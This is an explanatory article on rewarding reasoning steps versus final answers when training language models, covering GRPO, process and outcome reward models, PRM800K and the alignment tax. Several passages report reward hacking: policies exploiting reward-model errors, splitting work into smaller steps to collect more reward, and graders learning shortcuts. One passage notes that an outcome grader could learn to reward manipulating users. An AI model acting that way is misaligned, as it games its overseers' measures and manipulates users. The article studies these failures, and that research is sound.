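# When rewarding sound reasoning steps improves a model's final performance and when it costs performance

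## Reasoning steps, rewards and the alignment tax

A language model usually writes out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace, before it answers a hard problem. Developers training the model can reward the final answer, the quality of the steps, or both. Their choice affects how often the model is right and whether a person can check its reasoning, so it matters for AI safety as well as engineering. In 2023, OpenAI reported that rewarding correct steps also improved answers in mathematics. Researchers have since found gains, losses and no difference.

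### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score, and shifts towards actions that scored well. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents the method as a framework for making decisions in sequence, under uncertainty and with delayed consequences. The system's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, treated each reasoning step as one action, so their policy takes the problem and the steps so far and produces the next step. If the score comes only after the last step, the training procedure has to determine which steps contributed to it, which is called the credit assignment problem.

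Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the newest kind of training that developers apply after a model has learned to predict text. It suits subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. One algorithm for it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem the current policy writes a group of $G$ solutions. Each solution $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and GRPO turns the rewards into "advantages":

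$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in that solution more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the changes small. In the simplest version, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out in full, the reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the policy writes eight solutions and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the policy, however bad some of the reasoning was.

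That 1-or-0 score is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. GRPO can also use a process reward, which depends on the intermediate steps. In the process version in *DeepSeekMath*, a model scores every step and the algorithm normalizes the step scores across the group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones.

During training, an outcome reward can come from an answer key. New problems have no key, and steps rarely have one, so developers train reward models to supply the scores. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a whole solution is correct, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Uesato and colleagues built both kinds to output a prediction after every step but trained them on different labels. For the ORM, they labeled every step by whether the final answer was correct, so its score after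 a step estimates the chance that the solution will reach the correct answer. For the PRM, human annotators marked the first major mistake, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

Graders trained on different labels can still be similar. The ORM was trained on final-answer labels, but its predictions agreed with the human step labels more often (85% of the time) than with final-answer labels (77%). The researchers suspected that recognizing a good step was easier for the model than working out the answer internally, and they warned that this might be specific to mathematics.

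### Choosing among solutions and training the policy

Developers can use a reward model to choose among finished solutions or to train the policy, and people often confuse these two uses.

Choosing is usually done by best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N solutions and the one with the highest score becomes the output. The policy itself is unchanged. The possible gain is large because only one of the N solutions has to be good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the chance of at least one right answer as $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the chance that a single solution is right. At $p = 0.3$, ten samples contain a right answer about 97% of the time. Real reward models fall short of this ceiling because they sometimes prefer a wrong solution. According to the guide, their errors start to dominate somewhere between 64 and 256 samples.

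The best-known evidence for process rewards comes from using them to select solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues compared an ORM and a PRM by best-of-N selection over solutions from a fixed model, and deliberately did no reinforcement learning on that model. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes the method as directly training the model to produce reasoning that people endorse. That would be true of a policy trained against the PRM, but the experiments didn't include one. Selection remains a standard test. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, compares reward models by their average accuracy in picking from 8 to 128 candidates.

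Uesato and colleagues used a PRM both to select solutions and to train the policy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and selection reduced errors far more. Their starting policy, which had learned to imitate human-written solutions, got 41.1% of the problems wrong when it wrote one solution by always taking the most likely next token. Using the PRM to choose among 96 samples cut the error to 14.1%. To train with the PRM, they generated 96 candidates for each step, kept the one with the highest score, continued from there, and then had the policy imitate the results. The trained policy still got 34.4% wrong when it wrote a single solution. Training and selection together brought the error to 12.9%. Selection alone therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement on this dataset, though it required 96 samples per problem.

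Training can also amplify the reward model's errors, because the policy changes in response to the scores. If the reward model overrates some kind of step, the policy will learn to write more of it. Raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task is called reward hacking. Selection has a milder form of this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its main title with Lambert's book, points out that a larger N makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors. But selection can only find outputs that a fixed policy already writes, so a good result from selection is weak evidence about what training would do.

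### What a good step is

A reward for good reasoning steps could target soundness, progress or readability. A step is sound if it is true and follows from what came before it. Its progress is how much it changes the chance of reaching a correct final answer. It is readable if a person can follow it. A step can easily have some of these qualities without the others. Restating the problem in other words is sound but makes no progress. A lucky guess can make a lot of progress without any support. A correct derivation in private shorthand may be sound and make progress but still be useless to a reader.

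Step labels in practice mix the three. Lightman and colleagues asked labelers to mark a step neutral if it was appropriate, correct, and contained only computations that were easy to verify, and positive if it also advanced the solution. In an early phase, labelers built each solution from steps they had approved, and it often got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that made little progress. When the researchers later turned the labels into scores, they got the best results by counting neutral steps as good and multiplying the step probabilities, which makes the score closer to a measure of soundness. Uesato and colleagues' annotators also used a mixed rule, counting a step as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information or would have to be undone to reach the right solution.

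A reasoning trace can contain nonsense even when its arithmetic is correct. One of the word problems in that study asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained only on final answers correctly computed six masks a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and gave the right answer, 12. Even a clear trace may mislead, because written steps do not necessarily represent the computation inside the network, as the researchers caution. Safety researchers therefore also ask about monitorability, which is how well a reader of the trace can predict what the model will do.

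The mask solution is a flawed positive, meaning that it has the right final answer but at least one invalid step. To count such cases, Uesato and colleagues measured two error rates separately. Final-answer error is the share of problems the method answers wrongly. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contains at least one mistake. They restricted trace error to correct answers because wrong answers are easy to filter out, while bad reasoning behind a right answer is hard to notice.

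In their tests, a policy trained only on whether its final answers were right had nearly the same final-answer error as one trained to imitate human solutions, 23.5% versus 22.3%. The two policies' trace errors were 19.8% and 11.4%. Multiplying each trace error by the share of correct final answers gives flawed positives on about 15% of problems for the answer-trained policy and about 9% for the imitator. These estimates are noisy, and the 19.8% could be as low as 7.9% if both raters had to see a mistake or as high as 31.7% if one was enough.

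### Two mistakes that cancel

An invented example shows how far the scores can disagree. A school buys 6 boxes of 8 pencils, gives away 20 pencils, buys 5 more, and sells all it has left at 2 coins a pencil. How much does it take in? The correct intermediate results are 48, 28 and 33, and the answer is 66 coins. Suppose a model writes the trace in the table below. The chance of success is the fraction of correct answers the policy would get if it finished the problem many times from a given point in the trace. Before the first step, it is 0.80.

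| Step as written | Sound? | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 8 = 46 | No | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| 46 − 20 = 28 | No | 0.90 | +0.80 |
| 28 + 5 = 33 | Yes | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 33 × 2 = 66 | Yes | 1.00 | +0.05 |

The outcome reward is 1, the same as for a solution with no mistakes. Two of the four steps are sound, so the share of sound steps is one half. A stricter rule, which counts a step only if it and all earlier steps are correct, gives zero out of four because the first step is wrong.

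Scoring by progress gives the oddest result, because the false subtraction earns the largest reward in the trace for happening to bring the solution back to the right number. The four changes add up to 0.20, as they would for a flawless solution, because the sum is always the final chance minus the starting chance. Rewarding progress this way therefore changes which steps get credit but does not lower the total for a flawed positive.

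These differences carry over into training. If this solution is one of two right answers in a group of eight, GRPO with an outcome reward gives all four lines an advantage of +1.73, so "6 × 8 = 46" becomes more likely along with the rest. If each step instead earns 1 for soundness and 0 otherwise, and three quarters of the steps across the group are sound, the process version of GRPO assigns about −2.31 to the opening multiplication, −0.58 to the subtraction, +1.15 to the addition and +0.58 to the last line. Training then makes "6 × 8 = 46" less likely.

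The model may have computed 48 internally and written 46 by mistake, but we can't tell from the trace alone. Either way, someone who has to rely on the written working gets the wrong number.

### The alignment tax

If a safer way of training also makes a model worse at its job, developers have a reason to avoid it. This cost is called the alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *aligning adds time*, Yudkowsky argued that a careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less, than one that took every shortcut, even with the same ideas and computing resources.

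Language model researchers soon narrowed the term to mean a loss of measured performance. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave their models a long prompt of example conversations to make them more helpful, honest and harmless. Small models then did worse on other tasks, while large ones did about as well as before. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) uses the phrase for any additional cost of aligning a model, and argues that low-tax methods matter because a high tax encourages developers to leave capable systems unaligned.

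The tax can also be negative, when the safer method performs better. OpenAI claimed this for process supervision in mathematics. Whether such a claim holds up depends on what the comparison includes. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance from the expense of development and from delay before release, and proposes to measure lost performance by the extra computation a model needs, when in use, to catch up. If the safer model has to write two solutions for every one from its rival, the tax is 100%. The cleanest definition puts all the spending on both sides of the comparison:

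$$\text{tax}(C) = P_{\text{baseline}}(C) - P_{\text{safer}}(C)$$

Here $P$ is performance and $C$ is the total cost, including labels, training and the computation used for each answer. If the baseline solves 74% of problems and the safer method solves 70% at the same total cost, the tax is four percentage points. If the figures were reversed, the tax would be minus four points. Holding $C$ equal is hard. Lightman and colleagues gave their two reward models the same number of solutions to choose from, but the PRM had learned from about 800,000 human step labels, while a program could produce the ORM's labels by checking final answers.

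Psychologists have studied a related question in self-explanation, where students explain material to themselves as they learn. People who train models hold three main views on what to reward. The first is that developers should reward correct steps, because this pinpoints errors in the model's reasoning and yields both better answers and reasoning that people can check. The second is that they should reward only the final result, because results are easy to verify and the model can then find methods that no human grader would have thought to approve. The third is that they should reward a step if it raises the chance of a correct final answer, whether or not a grader would call the step correct.

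## The case for rewarding correct steps

If a ten-step solution ends in the wrong number, an outcome reward shows only that at least one step was wrong, while step labels show which one. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, and the position of the first mistake among ten steps can add as much as $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. Supporters of step rewards therefore expect a model to learn more from each labeled example.

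Lightman and colleagues point out that step labels add information only when a solution is wrong. Both step labels and outcome labels then show that the solution contains a mistake, but only step labels show where it is. If every step is correct, the two kinds of label give the same information.

Step rewards also deal with solutions that reach the right answer by luck. They give no reward for the line "2 days in a day" in the face-mask solution, even though the final answer is right.

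Some tasks have no answer key. In a mathematical proof the reasoning is the result, so a reward has to judge the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model to maximize the quality of its proofs as graded by a second trained model. Lightman and colleagues note that without an easily checked answer, a person can only establish that a solution is wrong by finding a mistake in it, so marking the first mistake takes little extra work.

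If all this is right, the method that produces more trustworthy reasoning should also produce better answers. OpenAI drew that conclusion in its 2023 announcement, writing that process supervision "incurs a negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain". It thought this could encourage developers to adopt the method, but said nobody yet knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

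### PRM800K and the 2023 result

The evidence behind the announcement was PRM800K, a set of human labels. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of GPT-4, which had learned only to predict text, to write solutions with one step per line. Labelers then marked the steps, and their roughly 800,000 labels cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. To get enough material, the researchers moved 4,500 problems from MATH's test set into training, which left 500 for testing.

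Labelers stopped at the first incorrect step. This kept labeling costs down and made the comparison with outcome labels cleaner, because labels beyond the first mistake would have given the process reward model (PRM) an even larger information advantage.

The researchers also chose which solutions to label, mostly picking wrong ones that their current best PRM had scored highly, because labeling obvious blunders does little to improve a PRM. Each of these solutions must contain at least one step that the PRM had scored incorrectly. They retrained the PRM several times during labeling and used each new version to select the next batch.

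"Let's Verify Step by Step" trained its outcome reward model on 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem. This training set was about ten times as large as the process reward model's and shared no solutions with it. Each model was meant to be the best the team could build.

In the main test, the fixed solution-writing model produced 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 problems, and each method picked one. The PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of problems and the ORM's on 72.4%, a difference of 29 problems. Majority voting, which takes the most common final answer, reached 69.6%. The PRM's lead over the ORM grew as the number of candidates increased. A bigger pool contains more wrong solutions that look right, so the growing lead suggests that the PRM was better at rejecting them.

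A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had found little difference in final performance between the two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues used a more capable model, much more human feedback and harder problems, any of which could explain the different result.

### The same solutions with different labels

The researchers acknowledged that training the two reward models on different solutions weakened their main test. The PRM was trained on a small, carefully chosen set with many persuasive errors, and the ORM on a large random one. The ORM's labels also counted solutions as correct when they reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

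Repeating the work with human labelers would have cost too much, so the team instead used the large PRM to label solutions for training much smaller reward models, whose base models had used roughly 200 times less computing power in pretraining. They labeled the same solutions in three ways and trained a small model on each set of labels. The first set came from the large PRM's assessment of each step, the second from its assessment of the whole solution, and the third from a check of the final answer.

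Models trained on step labels performed best at every dataset size, from one solution per problem to 200, when choosing among 500 candidates. Those trained on whole-solution verdicts from the large PRM came next, and those trained on final-answer checks came last. This is the most informative experiment in the paper because it separates two parts of the argument for step labels. The gap between final-answer checks and whole-solution verdicts mostly reflects the harm done by accepting solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, while the gap between whole-solution verdicts and step labels reflects the value of knowing where the mistake is.

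These results call for caution because all the step labels came from a model. A small grader that copies a large grader's step scores may benefit from imitating it more closely, and human labels would offer less of that benefit.

The small-scale setup also let the team measure how much their choice of which solutions to label had helped. Labeling the steps of mostly persuasive wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as efficient as labeling the steps of randomly chosen ones. Human labels were expensive, so this difference matters for any claim about cost. Retraining the model that chose the solutions was unstable and brought no further improvement.

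Lightman and colleagues then tested the large reward models on recent exams the models had not seen: three Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions. Each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
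| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

(The paper's text gives the total as 224, but the counts for the separate exams add up to 234.)

The PRM, which was trained on steps, came first on every exam, even in chemistry and physics. The ORM, which was trained on outcomes, did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, and its small overall lead over voting comes entirely from the AMC. The exams are short, though, and one question in AP Calculus is worth 2.2 percentage points.

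All of these results concern selection, so they show that step labels make a model better at judging finished solutions. Testing whether step rewards also make a model better at solving problems requires training the policy with them, which Lightman and colleagues did not do and described as a natural next step.

### Training a policy on its steps

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, ran such an experiment on a small scale. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with about 500 million parameters, on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of a solution's steps whose numerical result matched a step in the reference solution, with a penalty for writing more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. The outcome reward was the usual 1 or 0, and they also tried weighted mixtures:

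$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$$

The table below gives accuracy on all 1,319 test problems. The other columns describe the written reasoning on a sample of 45 problems, and the researchers reported them for only some of the policies.

| Reward | Right answers | Valid traces | Steps matching the reference | Deviation from reference length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
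| None (starting model) | 33.13% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 3.00 |
| Process only | 63.73% | 0.22 | 0.64 | 6.49 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 0.60 | 0.84 | 3.49 |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.40% | | | |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% | | | |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 0.40 | 0.77 | 3.64 |

Process reward alone beat outcome reward alone by ten percentage points, or about 130 problems. This appears to be the result that the 2023 paper lacked, because the policy itself was rewarded for its steps and gave more correct answers.

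But the process reward here measured agreement with a reference solution, not soundness. Suppose a problem asks for the price of three shirts at 12 coins each and three hats at 8. The reference multiplies first, getting 36 and 24, and then adds them to reach 60. A policy that adds 12 and 8 and then multiplies 20 by 3 has reasoned correctly, but only one of its two steps matches. The process reward also partly rewarded the outcome, because the last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces the answer. And it gave the policy information from human-written solutions that the outcome-only policy never received. The experiment therefore supports the claim that more detailed feedback helps a small model, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of rewarding valid reasoning.

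Accuracy was 49.30% with 10% process reward in the mixture, compared with 53.75% with none, which is not what we would expect if step rewards steadily helped. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted. The drop could also be chance, since they trained each policy only once. If chance can move accuracy by four or five points, the ten-point gap is less certain too, and they warn that it is indicative rather than statistically confirmed.

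The trace results are a bigger problem for the safety argument. Only 10 of the 45 sampled traces were valid under process reward alone, compared with 18 under outcome reward alone and 25 for the starting model. The process-only policy's traces were also the furthest from the reference length. This contradicts the paper's abstract, where they are described as more valid and closer to the reference length. The eight-trace gap between the two rewards could be chance, but the fall from 25 to 10 is harder to explain that way.

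The process-only policy had the lowest share of steps matching the reference, even though it was rewarded for almost exactly that. When the researchers had GPT-4o classify the errors, it often found contradictions and structural inconsistencies in that policy's long traces. They suspect that rewarding steps one at a time encourages reasoning that looks plausible line by line but doesn't hold together. The 90% mixture did much better, with 27 of 45 traces valid and accuracy only 2.6 points lower. If repeated runs confirmed these numbers, someone who cared about readable reasoning would choose the mixture.

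### Learning from failed attempts

Several larger experiments in 2026 got gains from step labels by using them more narrowly. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a PRM only to find the first error in each failed attempt.

They reasoned that failed attempts contain a lot of good work. In a sample of 3,000 failed attempts, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, according to the PRM's scores, and on average 34% of the steps came before that error. The team then had the model restart from these correct openings on 30 competition problems. On eight of them, at least one restart succeeded after all 32 original attempts had failed. The comparison somewhat favors the restarts, because the model got 32 new tries from each opening, but it does show that some failed attempts had started well.

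Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO) gives each token in an attempt with a right answer a value of 1. In a wrong attempt, it gives tokens in the correct opening 0.5 and later tokens 0. VPPO averages the values within each attempt, averages those results across the group, and subtracts the group average from every token's value.

A small example shows how VPPO differs from ordinary GRPO. Suppose two equally long attempts share a correct first half, then one reaches the right answer and the other makes a mistake. GRPO gives every token in the right attempt an advantage of +1 and every token in the wrong one −1, so the two updates to the shared opening cancel out. Under VPPO, the attempts have average rewards of 1 and 0.25, and the group average is 0.625. Every token in the right attempt gets +0.375, while the wrong attempt gets −0.125 for its opening and −0.625 for the rest. The shared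 opening therefore has a positive net advantage, and most of the penalty falls on the part that went wrong. If both attempts had failed halfway through, every advantage under GRPO would be zero, while VPPO would give the openings +0.25 and the remainders −0.25.

Liu and colleagues trained three models and compared VPPO with plain GRPO and with an earlier method that adds the PRM's average step score to the reward. These are average accuracies over eight mathematics tests, with 16 samples per problem:

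| Starting model | GRPO | Step scores added to the reward | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking mode | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

VPPO scored between 1.4 and 1.9 points higher than GRPO, but when the same PRM's raw scores were added to the reward, all three models scored lower than they did with GRPO. About two thirds of the 8-billion-parameter model's improvement came from one competition, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%. Each VPPO training step took about 1.1 times as long as a GRPO step.

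On 1,700 wrong solutions with known first errors, the PRM found the exact step of the first error 63.2% of the time. Most of its misses were harmless because it placed the error too early and so rewarded only correct steps. In 7.3% of cases, it placed the error too late and would have rewarded a bad step. The researchers also found the policy splitting its work into ever smaller steps, which earned it more reward, so they had to leave the last part of each correct opening unrewarded.

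Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, restricted step scores even further, to problems where every sampled solution fails. For their smaller starting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, such problems made up 45.6% of the MATH training problems and 82.9% of a harder set. Averaged over six tests, accuracy rose from 24.8% with GRPO to 27.8% for this model, and from 42.0% to 43.6% for one with 7 billion parameters. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements. Most of the 12% comes from one test of 30 problems, where the larger model solved three instead of two. When the team entirely replaced the answer check with step scores, the smaller model's average fell to 10.0%.

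Another way to limit step scores is to use them only to rank wrong solutions. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, took the wrong solutions to each problem and subtracted their average step score from each one's score. A wrong solution could then score higher than other wrong solutions, but wrong solutions as a group gained nothing from plausible reasoning. Over ten runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 74.9% on a 500-problem MATH test. The outcome-only baseline averaged 69.7%, despite sampling twice as many solutions per problem in training. Without the subtraction, accuracy dropped to 67.8%. Results with a larger model were mixed, as the method beat one outcome-only baseline by 81.5% to 77.3% on the MATH problems but lost to it by 57.0% to 66.0% on a set of AMC problems.

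All three methods still base the reward mainly on the answer check, and the step labels mainly help the policy learn from its failures. This supports the part of the argument about locating mistakes. The part about lucky answers remains largely untested here, because VPPO and VeriGate still give a right answer its full reward however bad its steps are. Either method would still reinforce the face-mask solution. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues add the step score to the reward for right answers, so a right answer with flawed steps can earn less than a sound solution, but it still receives the full outcome reward.

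Formal proofs allow a cleaner test. In the proof language Lean, a computer checks each step, so the labels don't depend on a fallible grader, and a proof with an invalid step can't pass as a success. A valid step may still not help finish the proof, however. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, trained a 7-billion-parameter prover with rewards for whole proofs, for steps, or for both, and treated everything from the first error onward as failed. With 64 attempts per theorem, the prover trained with both rewards proved 59.2% of a set of competition problems, compared with about 57.9% for whole-proof rewards and 56.8% for step rewards alone. On university-level problems, the combination and the whole-proof reward tied at 19%. With a second prover, the combination gained a point or less. Even exact labels brought only a modest improvement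 in this setup, and they worked best alongside a reward for finishing the proof.

There is some evidence from programming too. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training a model to write software tests that trigger a bug and also state the correct output. Applying each step's score to that step alone raised the share of tests that did both from 25.17% under GRPO to 27.69%. Combining the same scores into a single number for the whole attempt worked less well, as one would expect if the benefit comes from knowing where an attempt went wrong.

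Restricting step scores to failures does not guarantee a gain, however. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* followed VeriGate's rule of using the grader only when every sampled solution had failed, and compared several graders on six mathematics tests. GRPO without step scores averaged 63.0%, and only the paper's own grader clearly beat that. Training with a supervised PRM left the policy less accurate than it was before training.

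## The case for rewarding only the final result

Step scores can hurt a policy when the step grader is unreliable. Outcome rewards avoid this problem because they don't need a step grader. A program can compare an answer with an answer key, or run code against a set of tests, with almost no compute, and a policy has few ways to earn that reward except by being right. Supporters of outcome rewards think they also reinforce good steps. A step that tends to lead to right answers appears in more of the rewarded solutions, so training makes it more likely, and nobody has to decide beforehand what a good step looks like.

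The best-known example is R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained it with GRPO directly from a base model, without first training it on worked solutions. The researchers suspected that human-written solutions would limit the model, partly because people often leave out their checking and second thoughts. The reward depended only on the final answer and on whether the model had put its reasoning and answer between the right markers. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The solutions grew longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches.

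*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls this kind of training the standard way to produce strong reasoning, but notes that it is limited to tasks whose results can be checked.

### The 2022 comparison

Three years earlier, Uesato and colleagues had compared outcome and process feedback on grade-school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. Their most outcome-based policy was given five worked examples in its prompt and no other human reasoning. The researchers had it generate 96 solutions to each training problem, trained the model to imitate the ones with right answers, and repeated the cycle. They trained the comparison policy to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset. An answer is one to four tokens long, while a full solution is hundreds, so the outcome labels took far less work to write.

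The table shows the main results. Majority voting and the reward models both chose from 96 solutions per problem.

| Training of the policy | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
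| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final-answer labels produced nearly as many correct answers as training on the more expensive step labels, with or without a reward model. But training directly on final answers led to more reasoning errors, with a trace error of 12.4% at best, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. The researchers concluded that low trace error requires either step feedback or a reward model that imitates it.

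In the fifth row, however, a policy that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers had a trace error of only 3.7%. The 12.4% therefore comes from policies that had seen almost no human reasoning. Final-answer training did not visibly harm a policy that had already learned to write sound steps, at least when an ORM chose among its solutions. Each trace error was measured on only 200 correctly answered problems, and because the raters often disagreed, the 12.4% could be anywhere between 2.1% and 22.8%.

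Bad reasoning may also matter to someone who only wants answers. The researchers let each system skip the 30% of problems on which its reward model was least confident. This cut final-answer error about fivefold for the policy trained on human solutions, but only threefold for the one trained on final answers. They suspect a reward model's confidence is more accurate when the steps are reliable, though they did not test this.

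### Graders that learn to check steps from answers

The policy trained on scores from an outcome reward model (ORM) had a trace error of 5.5%, less than half that of the policy trained directly on answers. Its reasoning steps were better even though the ORM was trained only on answer labels, and neither model learned from human step labels or the dataset's written solutions.

The pencil problem from the introduction helps explain why the ORM's predictions agreed more with the step labels than with the answer labels. Some solutions that open with 6 × 8 = 48 succeed and others go wrong later, so the ORM's training labels for that opening vary. Solutions that open with 6 × 8 = 46 nearly always fail. An ORM that cannot compute the final answer internally will make the fewest errors by predicting success after the correct multiplication and failure after the wrong one, which is also how a human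 would label the two steps. If a solution opens correctly but fails because of a later mistake, the ORM's prediction for the opening matches the human label rather than its own training label.

Using the ORM to select solutions gives further evidence that its scores depend on the steps. When it chose among solutions from a policy trained to imitate human ones, trace error fell from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error counts only solutions with right answers, so a grader that merely recognized right answers could not have reduced it. ORM scores also worked well as rewards, reducing the same policy's single-solution error to 31.2%, compared with 34.4% for PRM scores. However, the PRM had only 1,560 labeled solutions to learn from, so this comparison is weak evidence about human step labels in general.

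All of this depends on mistakes usually leading to wrong answers, which Uesato and colleagues expect to happen more reliably in mathematics than elsewhere. If the outcome is a user's satisfaction rating, manipulating the user may raise it, and an ORM would then learn to score manipulation highly. Their rule of thumb is to use outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists and process feedback elsewhere. Process feedback requires someone who understands the task well enough to judge a step. Judging a step in the layout of a computer chip takes an expert, while anyone can measure the chip's area and power consumption.

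*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) turned the 2022 observation into a training method. A grader reads a problem and a candidate solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid, and gives a verdict on the outcome. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, and nobody checks its step labels. GRPO then reinforces everything the grader wrote in successful attempts, including the step labels.

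On ProcessBench, a grader has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. Training on 3,200 solutions raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) trained on machine-made step labels scored 78.3, and a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human labels, scored 56.5. Those two PRMs started from other models, so the gaps do not measure the value of the labels alone. A 4-billion-parameter instruction-following model improved much more when it wrote out its thoughts, gaining 13.9 points compared with 0.7 when it gave only labels.

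Fan and colleagues also derived a lower bound on how much the thoughts must reveal about the steps:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information that the written thoughts $Z$ add about the true step labels $Y$, beyond what the grader's internal representation $R$ held before it started writing. On the right, $H(D\mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome $D$ at that point. The formula subtracts from this a penalty for the grader's error rate, $P_e$, and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if all the step labels were known. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely before the grader writes anything (1 bit), 5% of its verdicts are wrong (0.29 bits), and knowing the step labels would still leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The thoughts must then add at least 0.6 bits of information about the step labels.

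The bound can't exceed one bit because the outcome is either yes or no, but locating the first mistake among ten equally likely steps takes 3.3 bits. The theorem therefore explains why a grader should attend to the steps at all, but it isn't enough to explain the high ProcessBench scores, which probably also depend on what the models already knew about checking mathematics.

In the experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, quickly got better at verdicts, but its step-checking peaked early and then got worse. The researchers think it had learned a shortcut to the verdict. On tasks where a model uses tools over many turns, accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, which may leave no wrong step to find.

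Getting better at checking steps also did little to help the long-reasoning grader pick the best of eight solutions. Training raised its ProcessBench score by 25 points, but its average accuracy when picking solutions rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%. And a model that has learned to check steps in other solutions won't necessarily write sound steps in its own.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

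DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 and gave three reasons for abandoning them. In general reasoning, it is hard to define where one step ends and the next begins. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labeling does not scale. They also wrote that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes more computing power and complicates training. They found PRMs good at ranking finished solutions and helpful in guiding a search, but thought these advantages too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

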